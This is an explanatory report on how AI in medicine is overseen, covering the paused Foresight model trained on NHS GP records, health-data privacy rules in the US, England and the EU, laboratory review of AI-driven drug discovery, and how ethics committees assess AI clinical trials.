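medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the privacy group's complaint about Foresight, gives the example of a woman who has had three children. NHS England removes her name, address, date of birth and NHS number, but the dates of her maternity care stay in. About 1,500 women give birth in England on an average day, so someone who knows the date of the first birth, perhaps from a social media post, has about 1,500 records to choose from. Suppose all those women had a second child, at some point evenly spread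 over the following 1,000 days. One or two of them would share the second date as well. If the same holds for a third child, the expected number of other women who match all three dates is about 0.0015. The remaining record is almost certainly hers, along with any abortion, depression or HIV test in it.

Foresight's training data held more than 10 billion events, or about 175 for each person. Two people will hardly ever share a history that long, so most people would stand out in the data.

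None of this means that anyone identified a patient from Foresight's data. Doing so would have required access to the secure environment and a reason to misuse it. pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'* reports that Luc Rocher, a researcher known for showing how easily people can be identified in anonymised datasets, welcomed the project's privacy controls. Those controls protected patients much more than removing their names did.

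UK law counts pseudonymised records as personal data. In 2022 a minister confirmed that NHS Digital, which then held the national datasets, treated pseudonymised records this way (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2022). The NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's announcement of Foresight was therefore misleading when it described data "from which personal information has been stripped away" (*Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*).

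### Rules in the United States, England and the EU

| | United States | England | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's choice | None under federal privacy law once records are de-identified | Two opt-outs, with large exceptions | An opt-out, which countries can override for some public purposes |
| Who approves a project | Whoever holds the data | NHS England for national data, usually with outside advice | A national health data access body |
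| Where researchers work | Wherever the contract allows | Usually a secure environment | A secure environment |
| What the public can see | Often nothing | A register of data uses | Applications, permits and results |

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. They can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including every date more precise than a year, or get an expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA then no longer applies, and a hospital can sell the records to an AI company without asking anyone. Removing the dates would keep the mother of three from being identified, since thousands of women had children in the same three years. But a model could also learn much less about how fast diseases develop, so developers have good reason to prefer the expert method.

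American patients who object have little recourse. Matt Dinerstein sued in 2019 after the University of Chicago's hospital gave Google several years of patient records for AI research. The records had no names but included dates and doctors' notes. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2023 because he could not show that the transfer had harmed him. Even patients whose records are re-identified might never be able to show harm, because they might not find out.

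England offers patients more choice, though the rules are hard to follow. Patients can tell their GP practice not to release their record for anything except care, or register a national opt-out from research and planning. The House of Lords Library reports that 5.69% had opted out by July 2026, which is well over three million people. But the national opt-out doesn't cover data that NHS England treats as anonymised, and it didn't cover emergency Covid-19 uses, so a patient who had opted out nationally could still be included in a pandemic dataset.

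When a peer questioned this in 2025, the minister replied that NHS England was following the policy and that the department kept it under review (Parallel Parliament, *Medical Records*, 2025). Officials were still working on reform in February 2026, according to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026). Patients have a separate legal right to object. *Win* (2025), by the campaign group Good Law Project, reports that NHS England conceded after months of legal pressure that it must consider each objection individually.

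The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders to make most kinds of health data available for approved secondary uses from March 2029. Secondary uses are those other than the patient's own care, and they expressly include training and testing AI. The requirement will extend to genetic data and clinical trial data in March 2031. Access bodies will normally have three months to decide on an application, and will release pseudonymised data only if anonymised data isn't sufficient. The regulation bans using the data for advertising or to set insurance premiums.

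Anyone in the EU will be able to opt out of having their records used, without giving a reason. But the opt-out won't affect permits that an access body has already granted, so a person who first hears about a model on the news will be too late to keep their records out of it. The system's success will also depend on whether 27 countries staff their access bodies properly, which no one can judge yet.

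### How Foresight got its data

In 2020 NHS Digital began collecting GP records for Covid-19 purposes only. According to medConfidential, the dataset held the entire coded GP history of every patient in England who hadn't opted out at their practice. NHS Digital agreed to share it, linked to hospital and other records, with a group of universities brought together by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK).

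Independent advisers reviewed that agreement eight times between June 2020 and November 2022, and a panel representing GPs advised on it in 2020 and 2021, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025). But the agreement left approving individual projects to the consortium's own board. A representative of NHS Digital, and of NHS England after the two merged in 2023, sat on the board and had to agree to each project.

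The arrangement made sense in 2020, when a month's delay could lead to deaths, and it was still running in 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025) lists 71 of the consortium's projects, most on subjects such as heart surgery during the pandemic. Project CCU078 is Foresight, "a generative artificial intelligence model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic".

Researchers at University College London and King's College London built Foresight on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but Meta had no access to the data (Ball, 2025, *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*). Foresight takes a series of medical events, such as a diagnosis and then a prescription, and predicts what comes next, much as a chatbot predicts text. The team had already tried the method on records from two NHS trusts, which run hospitals. According to NHS England's *Foresight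 AI case study*, the national version used more than 40,000 types of event from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon and Databricks provided the computing power but couldn't see the data or the model, which had to stay inside NHS England's secure environment.

The researchers have a good case for using everyone's records. Chris Tomlinson, who led the work, argued that a model can help all kinds of patients, including people from minority groups and people with rare diseases, only if their records are in its training data. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about 570 of 57 million records, but in only five of UK Biobank's 500,000, which is too few for an algorithm to learn much from.

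But this is mainly an argument against relying on volunteers. If the researchers had left out the 5.69% of patients who opt out, they would still have had about 538 of the 570, assuming people with the disease opt out at the usual rate. The need for large numbers also doesn't justify giving a project on this scale less independent scrutiny than a small one.

### The doctors' objection

The team announced Foresight in May 2025. On 13 May the National Data Guardian (2025), the official who advises the health service on confidentiality, told her panel that nobody had involved her office. Researchers had already trained the model when NHS England updated its own Advisory Group for Data two days later. NHS England described this use of data as "novel", according to the group's *AGD minutes* (2025).

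The Joint GP IT Committee, which represents the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), wrote to NHS England that month to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The doctors said they hadn't known that the project was training an AI model on GP data collected for Covid-19 research. They wanted NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office. The RCGP (2025) based its objection on GPs' position as data controllers.

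NHS England paused the project on 29 May, and the news came out in early June. It defended its actions in Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), saying that the GP panel had reviewed the overall agreement, that only approved researchers had worked on the data, and that staff checked all results before they left the secure environment. It also said in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* that its data protection officer would review the project and recommend any further action.

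NHS England had also barred new projects under the agreement, and it sent the last eight awaiting approval to its advisory group. On 12 June the Advisory Group for Data (2025) supported four of them. It declined to support the other four, including a study of emergency visits for dental problems, mostly because Covid-19 wasn't central enough to them. Members also asked whether any of the eight would use AI, and warned NHS England to find out what happened to models after a project ended.

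Nobody applied the same test to Foresight. Its data covered the pandemic, and its developers described the model as restricted to Covid-related research. But they also hoped it would predict heart attacks and new diagnoses, which would have been just as useful without a pandemic. A group that wouldn't support the dental study might well have turned Foresight down too.

### The complaint and the evidence for it

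medConfidential complained to the ICO on 6 July 2025. The complaint mixes points that official documents confirm with accusations that they don't.

| What medConfidential alleges | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| Foresight never went to the independent advisers | A minister confirmed that they did not review individual projects |
| GPs' representatives should have reviewed it | They reviewed the overall agreement, last in July 2021; medConfidential dates Foresight to 2023 |
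| The advisers didn't support most of the projects they eventually saw | They supported four out of eight |
| HDR UK deceived NHS England | NHS England's representative had to approve every project |
| NHS England's register had no entry for Foresight | The minister referred readers to the Data Science Centre's website for details of projects |
| The team never worked out how to show that the model held no personal data | NHS England said only that the model stayed in the secure environment |

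The accusation of deception looks weak because NHS England had someone present who could say no, but that makes NHS England's position worse. medConfidential also claims that everyone agrees the project skipped a required process, but NHS England plainly disagrees.

The ICO is responsible for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but it had not published a decision by early December 2026. NHS England's data protection officer hadn't published a conclusion either. The last entry on Foresight in the Advisory Group for Data's published *AGD minutes* (2025) appears to be from August 2025, when an official gave a spoken update in a confidential session. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone asked to see it. NHS England's web page still listed the project as paused in July 2026, but nobody had edited the page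 for a year. Foresight therefore seems to have been on hold for about 18 months, and patients still don't know what would restart it or what will happen to the model.

In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The app relied on a standard NHS formula, and the agreement didn't allow DeepMind to analyse the data with AI. In 2017, after a year-long investigation, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that the deal had broken data protection law and that patients would not have expected the hospital to use their records this way (The Verge, *Google's DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*). The ICO held the hospital responsible, as the data controller, and asked it to change its practices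 but did not fine it.

Foresight's privacy protections were much better, because its records were pseudonymised and never left the health service's control. But patients were similarly surprised, and this time the purpose was to train an AI model.

### Who could have noticed earlier

The doctors' committee was the check that worked. It had no formal power to stop Foresight, but NHS England depends on GPs for their patients' records and could hardly ignore them. The committee acted within weeks of the announcement, but that was about two years after the project began, if medConfidential has the date right, and a pause doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

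The independent advisers might have caught the problem in time, but under the 2020 agreement they no longer reviewed individual projects. The GP panel approved an arrangement for emergency research and had no say in what the consortium later did with it. Members of the public helped review projects for the Data Science Centre, but only as part of the consortium's own process.

An outsider could have found Foresight before the announcement, with some luck. The centre published plain-English summaries of its approved projects, and the words "generative artificial intelligence" appeared there. But NHS England's register, the obvious place to check, had an entry only for the overall agreement, according to medConfidential. Outsiders have good reason to ask the data controller about a project if it appears on a research group's website but not in the official register, if its reference number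 never appears in the advisers' minutes, or if the promises in its publicity go far beyond the purpose for which the data were collected.

GPs now have somewhat more say. By April 2026, the advisory group's independent members included a GP (Advisory Group for Data, 2026). More than 80% of practices have agreed to let researchers use their data for non-Covid studies through a separate service, OpenSAFELY (OpenSAFELY, 2026). Researchers send their code to the data and get back only summary results, and the service publishes a log of what they run. OpenSAFELY suits statistical studies better than training a large generative model, but the practices' response suggests that GPs will share records when asked first.

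The government is also setting up a Health Data Research Service, with £500 million of public money and £100 million from the charity Wellcome, to give researchers a single route to national health data. The first parts are due by the end of 2026. According to the Foresight announcement, the service would make projects like Foresight "much easier to support". A single route could also make it possible to keep one register that lists every AI model by name before training starts.

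## Checking AI work in the laboratory, before any person is involved

A company that has its data and models can search for drug targets and design molecules for months without outside permission. Outside review begins when physical experiments start, and it mostly covers dangers to laboratory staff, the neighbourhood and animals. It is largely left to the company to judge whether the AI system picked a sensible target.

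### Who can stop laboratory work

| Body | What it examines | What it can stop | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee | Organisms, genetic material, containment | The experiment | Whether the idea is any good |
| Animal committee or licensing authority | Harm to animals, alternatives, expected benefit | The animal study | How the software ranked the compounds |
| Funder | The proposal and progress reports | Its own payments | Work that someone else pays for |
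| Company reviewers | Anything they ask for | Any step | Nothing, but they work for the company |

US institutions that receive NIH funding for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. The rule often doesn't cover private laboratories without such funding, though a 1977 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, covers those in the city.

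Animal committees in the US include a vet and at least one outsider. They ask whether researchers could use fewer animals or none, and they can suspend a study. But the Animal Welfare Act does not cover mice and rats bred for research, which make up most laboratory animals. A company that uses only those and takes no federal money may therefore not legally need a committee, though many have one anyway. In the UK and the EU, the law protects all vertebrates, and a public authority weighs the harm to the animals against the likely benefit before it allows a project. This assessment is the closest early drug research comes to outside scientific review, because the benefit depends partly on whether the compound is worth testing.

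Inside companies, the strictest rules apply to the formal safety studies that support a first trial in people. The FDA requires these studies to have a quality assurance unit separate from the staff who run them. Drug discovery has no equivalent requirement, and the FDA's draft guidance on AI doesn't cover it either. The outside bodies in the table would have had little occasion to ask why Insilico's software ranked TNIK first.

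### What the EU AI Act leaves out

Article 2(6) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on an AI system before it goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions.

The research exclusion is not limited to universities, so a drug company's in-house program for finding drug targets appears to qualify. But the word "sole" narrows the exclusion considerably. A general chatbot that a chemist uses to plan experiments was not built specifically for science, so its maker keeps its duties under the Act. The exclusion also does not cover a research program's later use in diagnosing patients. EU laws on personal data, laboratory animals and genetically modified organisms apply whether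 or not the exclusion does.

Repealing the exclusions would add few duties for software that chooses drug targets. The Act's heaviest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Choosing a drug target is not on the list.

### How a small error travels

Much of the newer research software consists of agents, which are AI systems that plan a series of steps and carry them out using outside tools such as databases. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that had to find out whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going, and the article is about what happens when the next decision is based on a wrong answer.

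If an AI agent wrongly reports a liver problem, the team may drop a good compound. If it misses a real one, the compound goes forward, and the problem may not be found until someone examines the test animals' livers.

Such mistakes spread because each step uses the results of earlier ones. *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on 200 chemistry questions that each needed two to six dependent requests to software tools (3.15 on average). The trained models made about 95% of the correct tool choices and obtained 88 to 89% of the correct results, but they answered only 68.5% and 64% of the questions correctly. Compounding errors would produce roughly these scores, since 0.88 to the power 3.15 is about 0.67. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than these two, but people also give them much longer tasks.

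A faulty step can look almost right. Chemistry software represents a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, and if an agent changes one character, a tool may return a valid result for a different molecule. *DrugCoding* (2026), which presents a programming agent for drug discovery, counts the failures in which an agent chose the right tools but gave them the wrong inputs. The new agent had 132 such failures, and the three agents it was compared with had between 573 and 611 each. Much of the difference came from errors in molecule strings and in the masks used to edit molecules.

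Checking intermediate results can stop an error from spreading to later steps. In an example in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026), one agent accepts a wrong product for a chemical reaction and then calculates that product's properties. Another agent validates the product first, corrects it, and calculates the properties of the right molecule.

### Errors that raise no alarm

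An agent can also do everything correctly and still get a wrong answer. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for requests to biology databases that seem to succeed but return incomplete answers without alerting the user. For instance, a database might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then describes these as "the records".

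The researchers had an AI system read the databases' manuals and other documentation to find likely faults, and wrote queries that would expose each one. They then checked 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures, or 46%. They built every test around a suspected fault, so 46% is not an agent's everyday error rate. The more useful finding is that 77 of the 91 failures came from the interface through which the database supplies data to programs, or from the code connecting the agent to that interface.

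The website of AMPSphere, a database of microbe-killing peptides, gives the probability that a peptide will destroy red blood cells, but the data AMPSphere supplies to programs leaves that out. An AI agent using that data would therefore miss a safety warning that a scientist browsing the site would see.

The agent usually reported obvious failures, such as a database being unavailable, but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete. It ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model. A stronger model might detect more of the gaps, but it couldn't read a field that the database didn't send.

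Agents make ordinary scientific mistakes as well. *TxBench-PP* (2026) tests agents on the pharmacology that comes before human trials. Researchers read 1,834 failed runs by hand, and where they could identify a scientific error, 71% of the errors concerned method or calibration. In one task, the agent had to use data from a gene-editing experiment to list the genes that cells need to survive. A drug company might choose its next target from such a list. The agent did not remove the editing guides that matched several places in the genome, so its list contained many false results.

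### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose an AI agent works through 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of an unnoticed error. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.99 to the power 50, or 60.5%. So about 39.5% of runs contain at least one error, and the average is 0.5 errors per run.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that, in practice, errors in different steps are correlated because each step builds on the agent's own earlier output. The effect depends on how they are correlated. If errors cluster in certain runs while the average stays at 1% per step, fewer runs go wrong, but those that do contain more errors. In the extreme case, 1% of runs are wrong at every step and the other 99% have no errors.

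If the first error spoils every later step, because they all use the bad result, the share of runs with an error is still 39.5%. But the chance that step k is wrong becomes 1 − 0.99^k. Adding this up over 50 steps gives an average of about 10.9 wrong steps per run, up from 0.5. Runs with an error average about 28 wrong steps.

Repeating an analysis is also a poor check when every run relies on the same source. If a database returns only some of the matching results, ten runs of the same agent will probably give the same wrong answer, and a different AI system that uses the database may give it too. A reviewer learns more by looking up one important fact in an independent source.

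### Where to put human checks

Where checks are placed matters more than how many there are. Suppose one check at the end of the 50-step run catches 80% of the runs that contain an error. About 7.9% of all runs then get through with an undetected error. With five checks, each covering ten steps and catching 80% of the faulty stretches, the figure rises to about 9.2%. The five checks do make errors easier to find, and they save work because the team has to redo at most ten steps when a check catches an error. But they take up more of the reviewers' time, so it makes sense to check just before a mistake would become expensive or impossible to undo.

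One such point is the start of a costly or irreversible step. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, singles out the moment when an agent's decision becomes an action in another system, because one wrong setting can make a reasonable plan harmful. OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one had people check at this point. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed a way to improve a reaction that medicinal chemists use. Chemists made minor corrections to the procedures and gave final approval for the experiments. The automated laboratory ran 10,080 reactions. The chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials, and yields rose for 11 of them. These manual tests were a good check because they did not depend on the automated laboratory.

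Before a company doses any animals, someone should also check the few facts that justify the study, such as the compound's structure and known side effects, against the original sources. The animal committee will usually take those facts from the application, so it is badly placed to catch an error in them.

People should also check a result before it is used to make the next choice, especially the choice of drug target. *Mozi* (2026), which proposes a system for supervising drug-discovery agents, gives the example of an agent that selects a variant of a protein with no role in the disease. Every later calculation could then be correct but useless. *Mozi* therefore divides the work into stages, and the results of each stage must pass a quality test before the next begins.

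A good overall score is not enough for such a test. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) studied an agent that used a model's predictions of which of 2,009 compounds would block a channel in the heart, a known safety risk. The agent picked 402 compounds for measurement and separately decided which of the 2,009 could go forward without a laboratory test. The researchers compared its choices with those it made when the prediction model was working normally. Under one of two altered conditions, the list changed in six cases out of eight, and so did the testing decisions. Every swap on the list replaced one known blocker with another, so the list still held 351 blockers out of 402, and checking only that total would not have revealed the change. The changed testing decisions are more worrying because they determine which compounds skip a safety test.

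Companies have a legal reason to do some of this checking. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) describes review by a qualified person as the legal backstop for AI-generated evidence, and warns that a submission without independent human validation may not meet the FDA's standards for data. But this reason applies only to what a company submits, which doesn't include the compounds it dropped.

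### Hazardous biology

Work with dangerous organisms can do harm even if it never leads to a drug, so it gets the strictest review at this stage. The biosafety committee assigns each experiment to one of four levels of containment. US policy adds a review of whether the benefits justify the risks for a narrow group of experiments that could produce results open to misuse or make a germ more dangerous. The institution or the funder can demand changes to the experiment or refuse it.

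These rules have been unsettled since 2025. A 2024 White House policy that widened the extra review was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the policy within 120 days, pause federal funding for the most dangerous work of this kind and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The deadline passed in September without a replacement. NIH made biosafety committees publish the minutes of meetings held from June 2025 onward, so outsiders can see more of what they approve.

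This system is hard to apply to AI-designed biology, because an AI system can design a protein or gene without a laboratory. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee purely computational work. The first outsider to see a design may therefore be the company that receives the order for the DNA. Many large suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had worked with suppliers to update the screening software for AI-designed proteins.

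In the United States, this screening has largely been voluntary or tied to federal funding. A bill introduced by senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in early 2026 would make it compulsory, as would the European Commission's December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act in the EU. Screening can reach a private company with no public funding, which is an advantage over committee review. But a supplier sees only the order, so it knows much less than a committee about what the customer plans to do.

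### How much review early work needs

There is a strong case for light review of ordinary drug design on a computer, because nobody takes the compound at this stage and most candidates fail anyway. Simple laboratory tests also catch many errors. *Crucible* (2026), which tested 14 AI models on 1,078 chemistry tasks, recorded at least one imperfect answer on 1,005 of them. When the task was to design a molecule, the most common failure was that the molecule did not bind to its target as required. A basic binding test would reveal this, whereas requiring a committee to approve thousands of designs beforehand would mainly add delay.

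But this argument works only for bad compounds that an AI system puts forward. If the system rejects a good compound, no later experiment corrects the mistake, because nobody tests the compound. A company can look for such errors by testing a random sample of the rejects. If 2% of the rejected compounds were good, a sample of 50 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Testing that sample is a modest expense for a company that relies on the system for every project, but no outside body requires it.

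The argument for light review is also much weaker for research on animals and hazardous organisms, since the harm can happen during the research. Making the strictness of biosafety review depend on who funds the research makes little sense, because a leak from a private laboratory would be just as dangerous as one from a university. For the rest of early discovery, a dated log would be cheaper than another committee. It should record what the AI agent looked up, what it got back, which options it rejected and who approved the next step. An ethics committee or regulator could ask for the log if the compound ever came to them for review.

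## Ethics review before people take part

Before anyone takes a drug that an AI system designed, an ethics committee has to approve the trial. In the United States this committee is an institutional review board (IRB). Congress made IRBs a condition of federal health research funding in 1974, after the Tuskegee syphilis study. According to IFP, a US think tank, the FDA adopted its own rules in 1981, and these cover trials of any product it regulates, whoever pays for them. A private company needs an IRB's approval to test a drug on people, even though it may be able to avoid review by a biosafety committee. But AI research that uses only people's data often needs no ethics review.

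### What the committee decides

A US board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. An NHS committee in the UK can have up to 18, and at least a third must be lay people.

Before the committee approves a study, it must find that the researchers have reduced the risks as far as they reasonably can, and that the remaining risks are acceptable given the likely benefits. The researchers must select participants fairly, which rules out choosing people because they are easy to recruit or pressure. Participants must also receive information they can understand and must agree freely to take part, although the committee can waive consent for some low-risk studies.

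The committee can approve the study, require changes or refuse it. A US hospital or university can't overrule a refusal by its own review board. The board reviews riskier studies at least once a year, and it can suspend a study if the researchers break the board's conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. In the EU, if a country's ethics committee refuses a drug trial, the trial can't go ahead anywhere in that country.

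These are strong powers, but committees work mostly from documents. For its report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 11 organisations that run IRBs. Only six of them made routine visits to research sites.

In October 2024, the World Medical Association, which represents national doctors' associations, revised its Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known statement of research ethics. Under the new text, ethics committees should have enough resources, independence from sponsors, at least one member of the general public, and the right to suspend research. The text doesn't mention AI, but it says a committee should approve and monitor databases of "re-identifiable" data that researchers will use indefinitely. The declaration is not law, and national laws often require much less.

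### Three AI studies

| Study | United States | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on de-identified records | Usually no review | Usually no review if the researchers can't identify patients | Depends on national law |
| AI tool running silently beside ordinary care | Often, unless the study is exempt or counts as quality improvement | Usually, if people outside the care team can identify patients | Depends on national law and on whether device rules apply |
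| AI system that chooses doses in a drug trial | Full committee | Full committee | Ethics review in each country where the trial runs |

*Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) sets out steps that a US board can follow to decide whether a study needs review. The MRCT Center, a Harvard-affiliated research centre, wrote it with WCG, a commercial review company. The early steps are to ask whether the work is research and whether it involves human participants. Under US rules, people count as participants only if researchers interact with them or use information that identifies them. A study that trains a model on the de-identified records of millions of patients may therefore have no participants in the legal sense.

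Research that uses only existing data can miss ethics review because records can count as de-identified even when a code still links them to patients, provided that the researchers can't get the key. But a detailed medical history can identify someone without any key, as in the example of the mother of three. The MRCT Center therefore suggests that boards also ask whether anyone could link the data back to a person. A committee reviewing such a project should ask where the records came from, what patients were told at the time, and whether the finished model will leave the secure environment. Sending every small study of old records to a full committee would waste a lot of time, but a generative model trained on a whole country's records should get at least a short independent review.

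In a silent study, an AI tool makes predictions about real patients, but the staff treating them don't see the predictions. Researchers later compare these with what happened. The physical risk is low, and committees can usually waive consent because asking thousands of patients would be impractical. Some hospitals treat such work as local quality improvement, which generally needs no review, but a plan to sell the tool to other hospitals is a good reason to doubt that label.

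The hardest decision in a silent study is what to do when the tool finds something the doctors missed. Suppose it reads 5,000 chest scans and 100 of the patients have cancer. Radiologists find 90 of them and clear everyone else. The tool flags eight of the ten they missed, but also 5% of the 4,900 healthy patients, or 245 people. Only about 3% of the cleared patients it flags have cancer. Having a radiologist look again at those 253 scans within a week or so seems a modest amount of work for finding eight cancers, whereas calling all 253 patients back would frighten many people unnecessarily. The committee should ask who will look at the hidden results, how soon, and what would make the researchers tell a patient's doctor.

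The third study, a lung fibrosis trial in which software sets each patient's dose from weekly blood tests, is riskier. The full committee must review it in all three places, and the drug regulator must also authorise it. The software may count as a medical device under test, which can bring in a second set of rules. The committee should ask how the software performed in a silent study and what maximum dose it can order. That limit should be enforced outside the AI model, for instance by a pharmacy system that rejects any dose above the highest already tested in people.

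Institutional review boards (IRBs) can give too little attention to software that chooses participants. The MRCT Center classes recruitment tools as research administration, which may fall outside an IRB's remit. But the board has to find that selection is fair, and it can hardly do so without knowing how a program picks people from hospital records. It should ask the researchers to check by hand a sample of the patients the program did not select.

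### Questions to ask the researchers

The MRCT Center framework contains dozens of questions. These five are a good start for a committee member, and a patient thinking of joining a study can ask them too.

1. Who can override the AI, and when? A named doctor should see each recommendation before it takes effect and be free to reject it. The committee should also ask for a count of overrides. If doctors accept all of the first 500 recommendations, either the software is very good or nobody is really checking, and an independent doctor should review a sample to find out which.
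2. What will participants be told? WCG advises that the consent form should cover AI if it makes treatment decisions. The form should also say what the AI can decide, how it might be wrong and which doctor is responsible. There is less reason to mention fixed software inside an ordinary scanner, since a long list of programs would bury the important information.
3. What happens if the developers update the model during the study? Suppose 60 patients use a version that helps 40% of them, and the next 40 use one that helps 60%. The trial will report that the AI helped 48%, which describes neither version. It is simplest to lock the model until the trial ends. If it has to change, the plan should state in advance which changes go back to the committee and how the team can return to the old version.
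4. How will the researchers notice if the AI fails more often in some groups? Good average results can hide this. If the AI gives a wrong dose to 6% of people in a minority group and the trial includes only 20 of them, there is a 29% chance that it will make no errors in that group at all. With 50 people, the chance falls to about 5%. The researchers should report errors by group and say which groups are too small to judge.
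5. Can people withdraw their data after training? Usually they can't, and SDSU's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research*, the guidance of San Diego State University, tells researchers to warn participants of this. The FDA also expects sponsors to keep trial data collected before a person withdrew, because deleting it could bias the results. But that is no reason to use the data in future AI products, so the form should let people join the trial and refuse the later use.

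### How well committees work

Nobody knows how well IRBs protect people. GAO found that the two federal agencies responsible for IRBs checked whether boards followed the rules but had never assessed whether reviews kept participants safe. The agencies also inspect few of the roughly 2,300 active boards. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA completed about 133 inspections a year, and the Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees federally funded health research, completed about seven.

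By December 2025 the health department had held meetings on how to measure effectiveness but had adopted no new measure. GAO had by then closed its recommendation on this as implemented. The Office for Human Research Protections said staff cuts were slowing its work on GAO's other recommendations.

There is better evidence that committees disagree with each other. Lee Green and colleagues submitted one low-risk observational study to 43 IRBs at US veterans' hospitals and reported the results in 2006. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too dangerous. Twelve asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants. Since 2020, most federally funded studies at several US sites have had to use a single IRB. This prevents conflicting decisions about the same study but doesn't ensure that the chosen board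 is right.

In *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, Baugh, Bolcic‐Jankovic and colleagues (2025) surveyed 148 people who chaired or helped to chair IRBs at US medical schools and hospitals. Of these, 91% said their board did an excellent or very good job of weighing risks and benefits in early trials. Yet 38% did not call their board "very prepared" to analyse the risks to participants, and 42% did not call it "very prepared" to judge what could be learned from a trial. Respondents whose boards reviewed more early trials tended to rate them as better prepared.

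About 73% of respondents said their boards relied to a great extent on the investigator's brochure, a summary of earlier evidence that the sponsor provides, and 91% took some reassurance from the FDA's permission to test the drug. The boards therefore rely partly on the FDA's review, and both rely on the sponsor's account of the evidence.

The survey, answered in 2022 and 2023, was not about AI. One of the few recent studies that is, *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (Haule, Mloka and Aboud, 2026), is based on interviews with 25 members and staff of ten committees in Tanzania. The interviewees had plenty of general experience but lacked technical knowledge of AI. One head of a committee's office said staff could check that the forms were complete but couldn't assess whether an algorithm was fair. Another said that monitoring AI studies after approval was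 "nearly impossible with current resources". *Proceedings from the CIHLMU 2025 symposium* reports a similar gap in knowledge on Mozambique's national committee, whose members are unpaid volunteers and still review AI protocols on paper.

These two countries have far less money for ethics review than the US or the UK, so their problems may be worse. But richer committees haven't settled how to review AI either. Huang, an IRB reviewer at Emory University, told research teams in an August 2026 presentation, *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, that institutions' approaches were still evolving. Many of the 38 studies covered by *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* reported that boards had too little expertise even in ethics. The EU's ethics appraisal scheme lists AI concerns for applicants to address but gives reviewers no guidance on judging the answers,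 according to *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*.

Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* suggests adding an AI specialist to the board or consulting one from outside. A permanent member seems the better choice for a board that sees many AI studies, because boards don't often ask for outside help. In the survey by Baugh and colleagues, only 8% of respondents relied heavily on outside experts for early trials. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose matching the depth of review to how mature an AI project is and how much it could affect people. A board with one specialist could then use the specialist's time on software that sets doses, and give a silent study a lighter review.

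### Committees that charge for review

Many sponsors now pay a commercial board to review their trials. GAO found that independent boards, which are outside the institutions that run or sponsor research, reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, did about 92% of the independent boards' reviews in 2021, or about 44% of all reviews of this research. The pandemic may have inflated that last figure by disrupting university boards.

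A board that often refuses studies may lose customers, which creates a conflict of interest. Senator Warren's office (2023), which had helped to request the GAO investigation, argued that private equity had made conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight worse. In 2009, GAO investigators tested three independent boards by sending them a fake trial of an invented medical device. Two boards refused it, and the one that approved it later closed.

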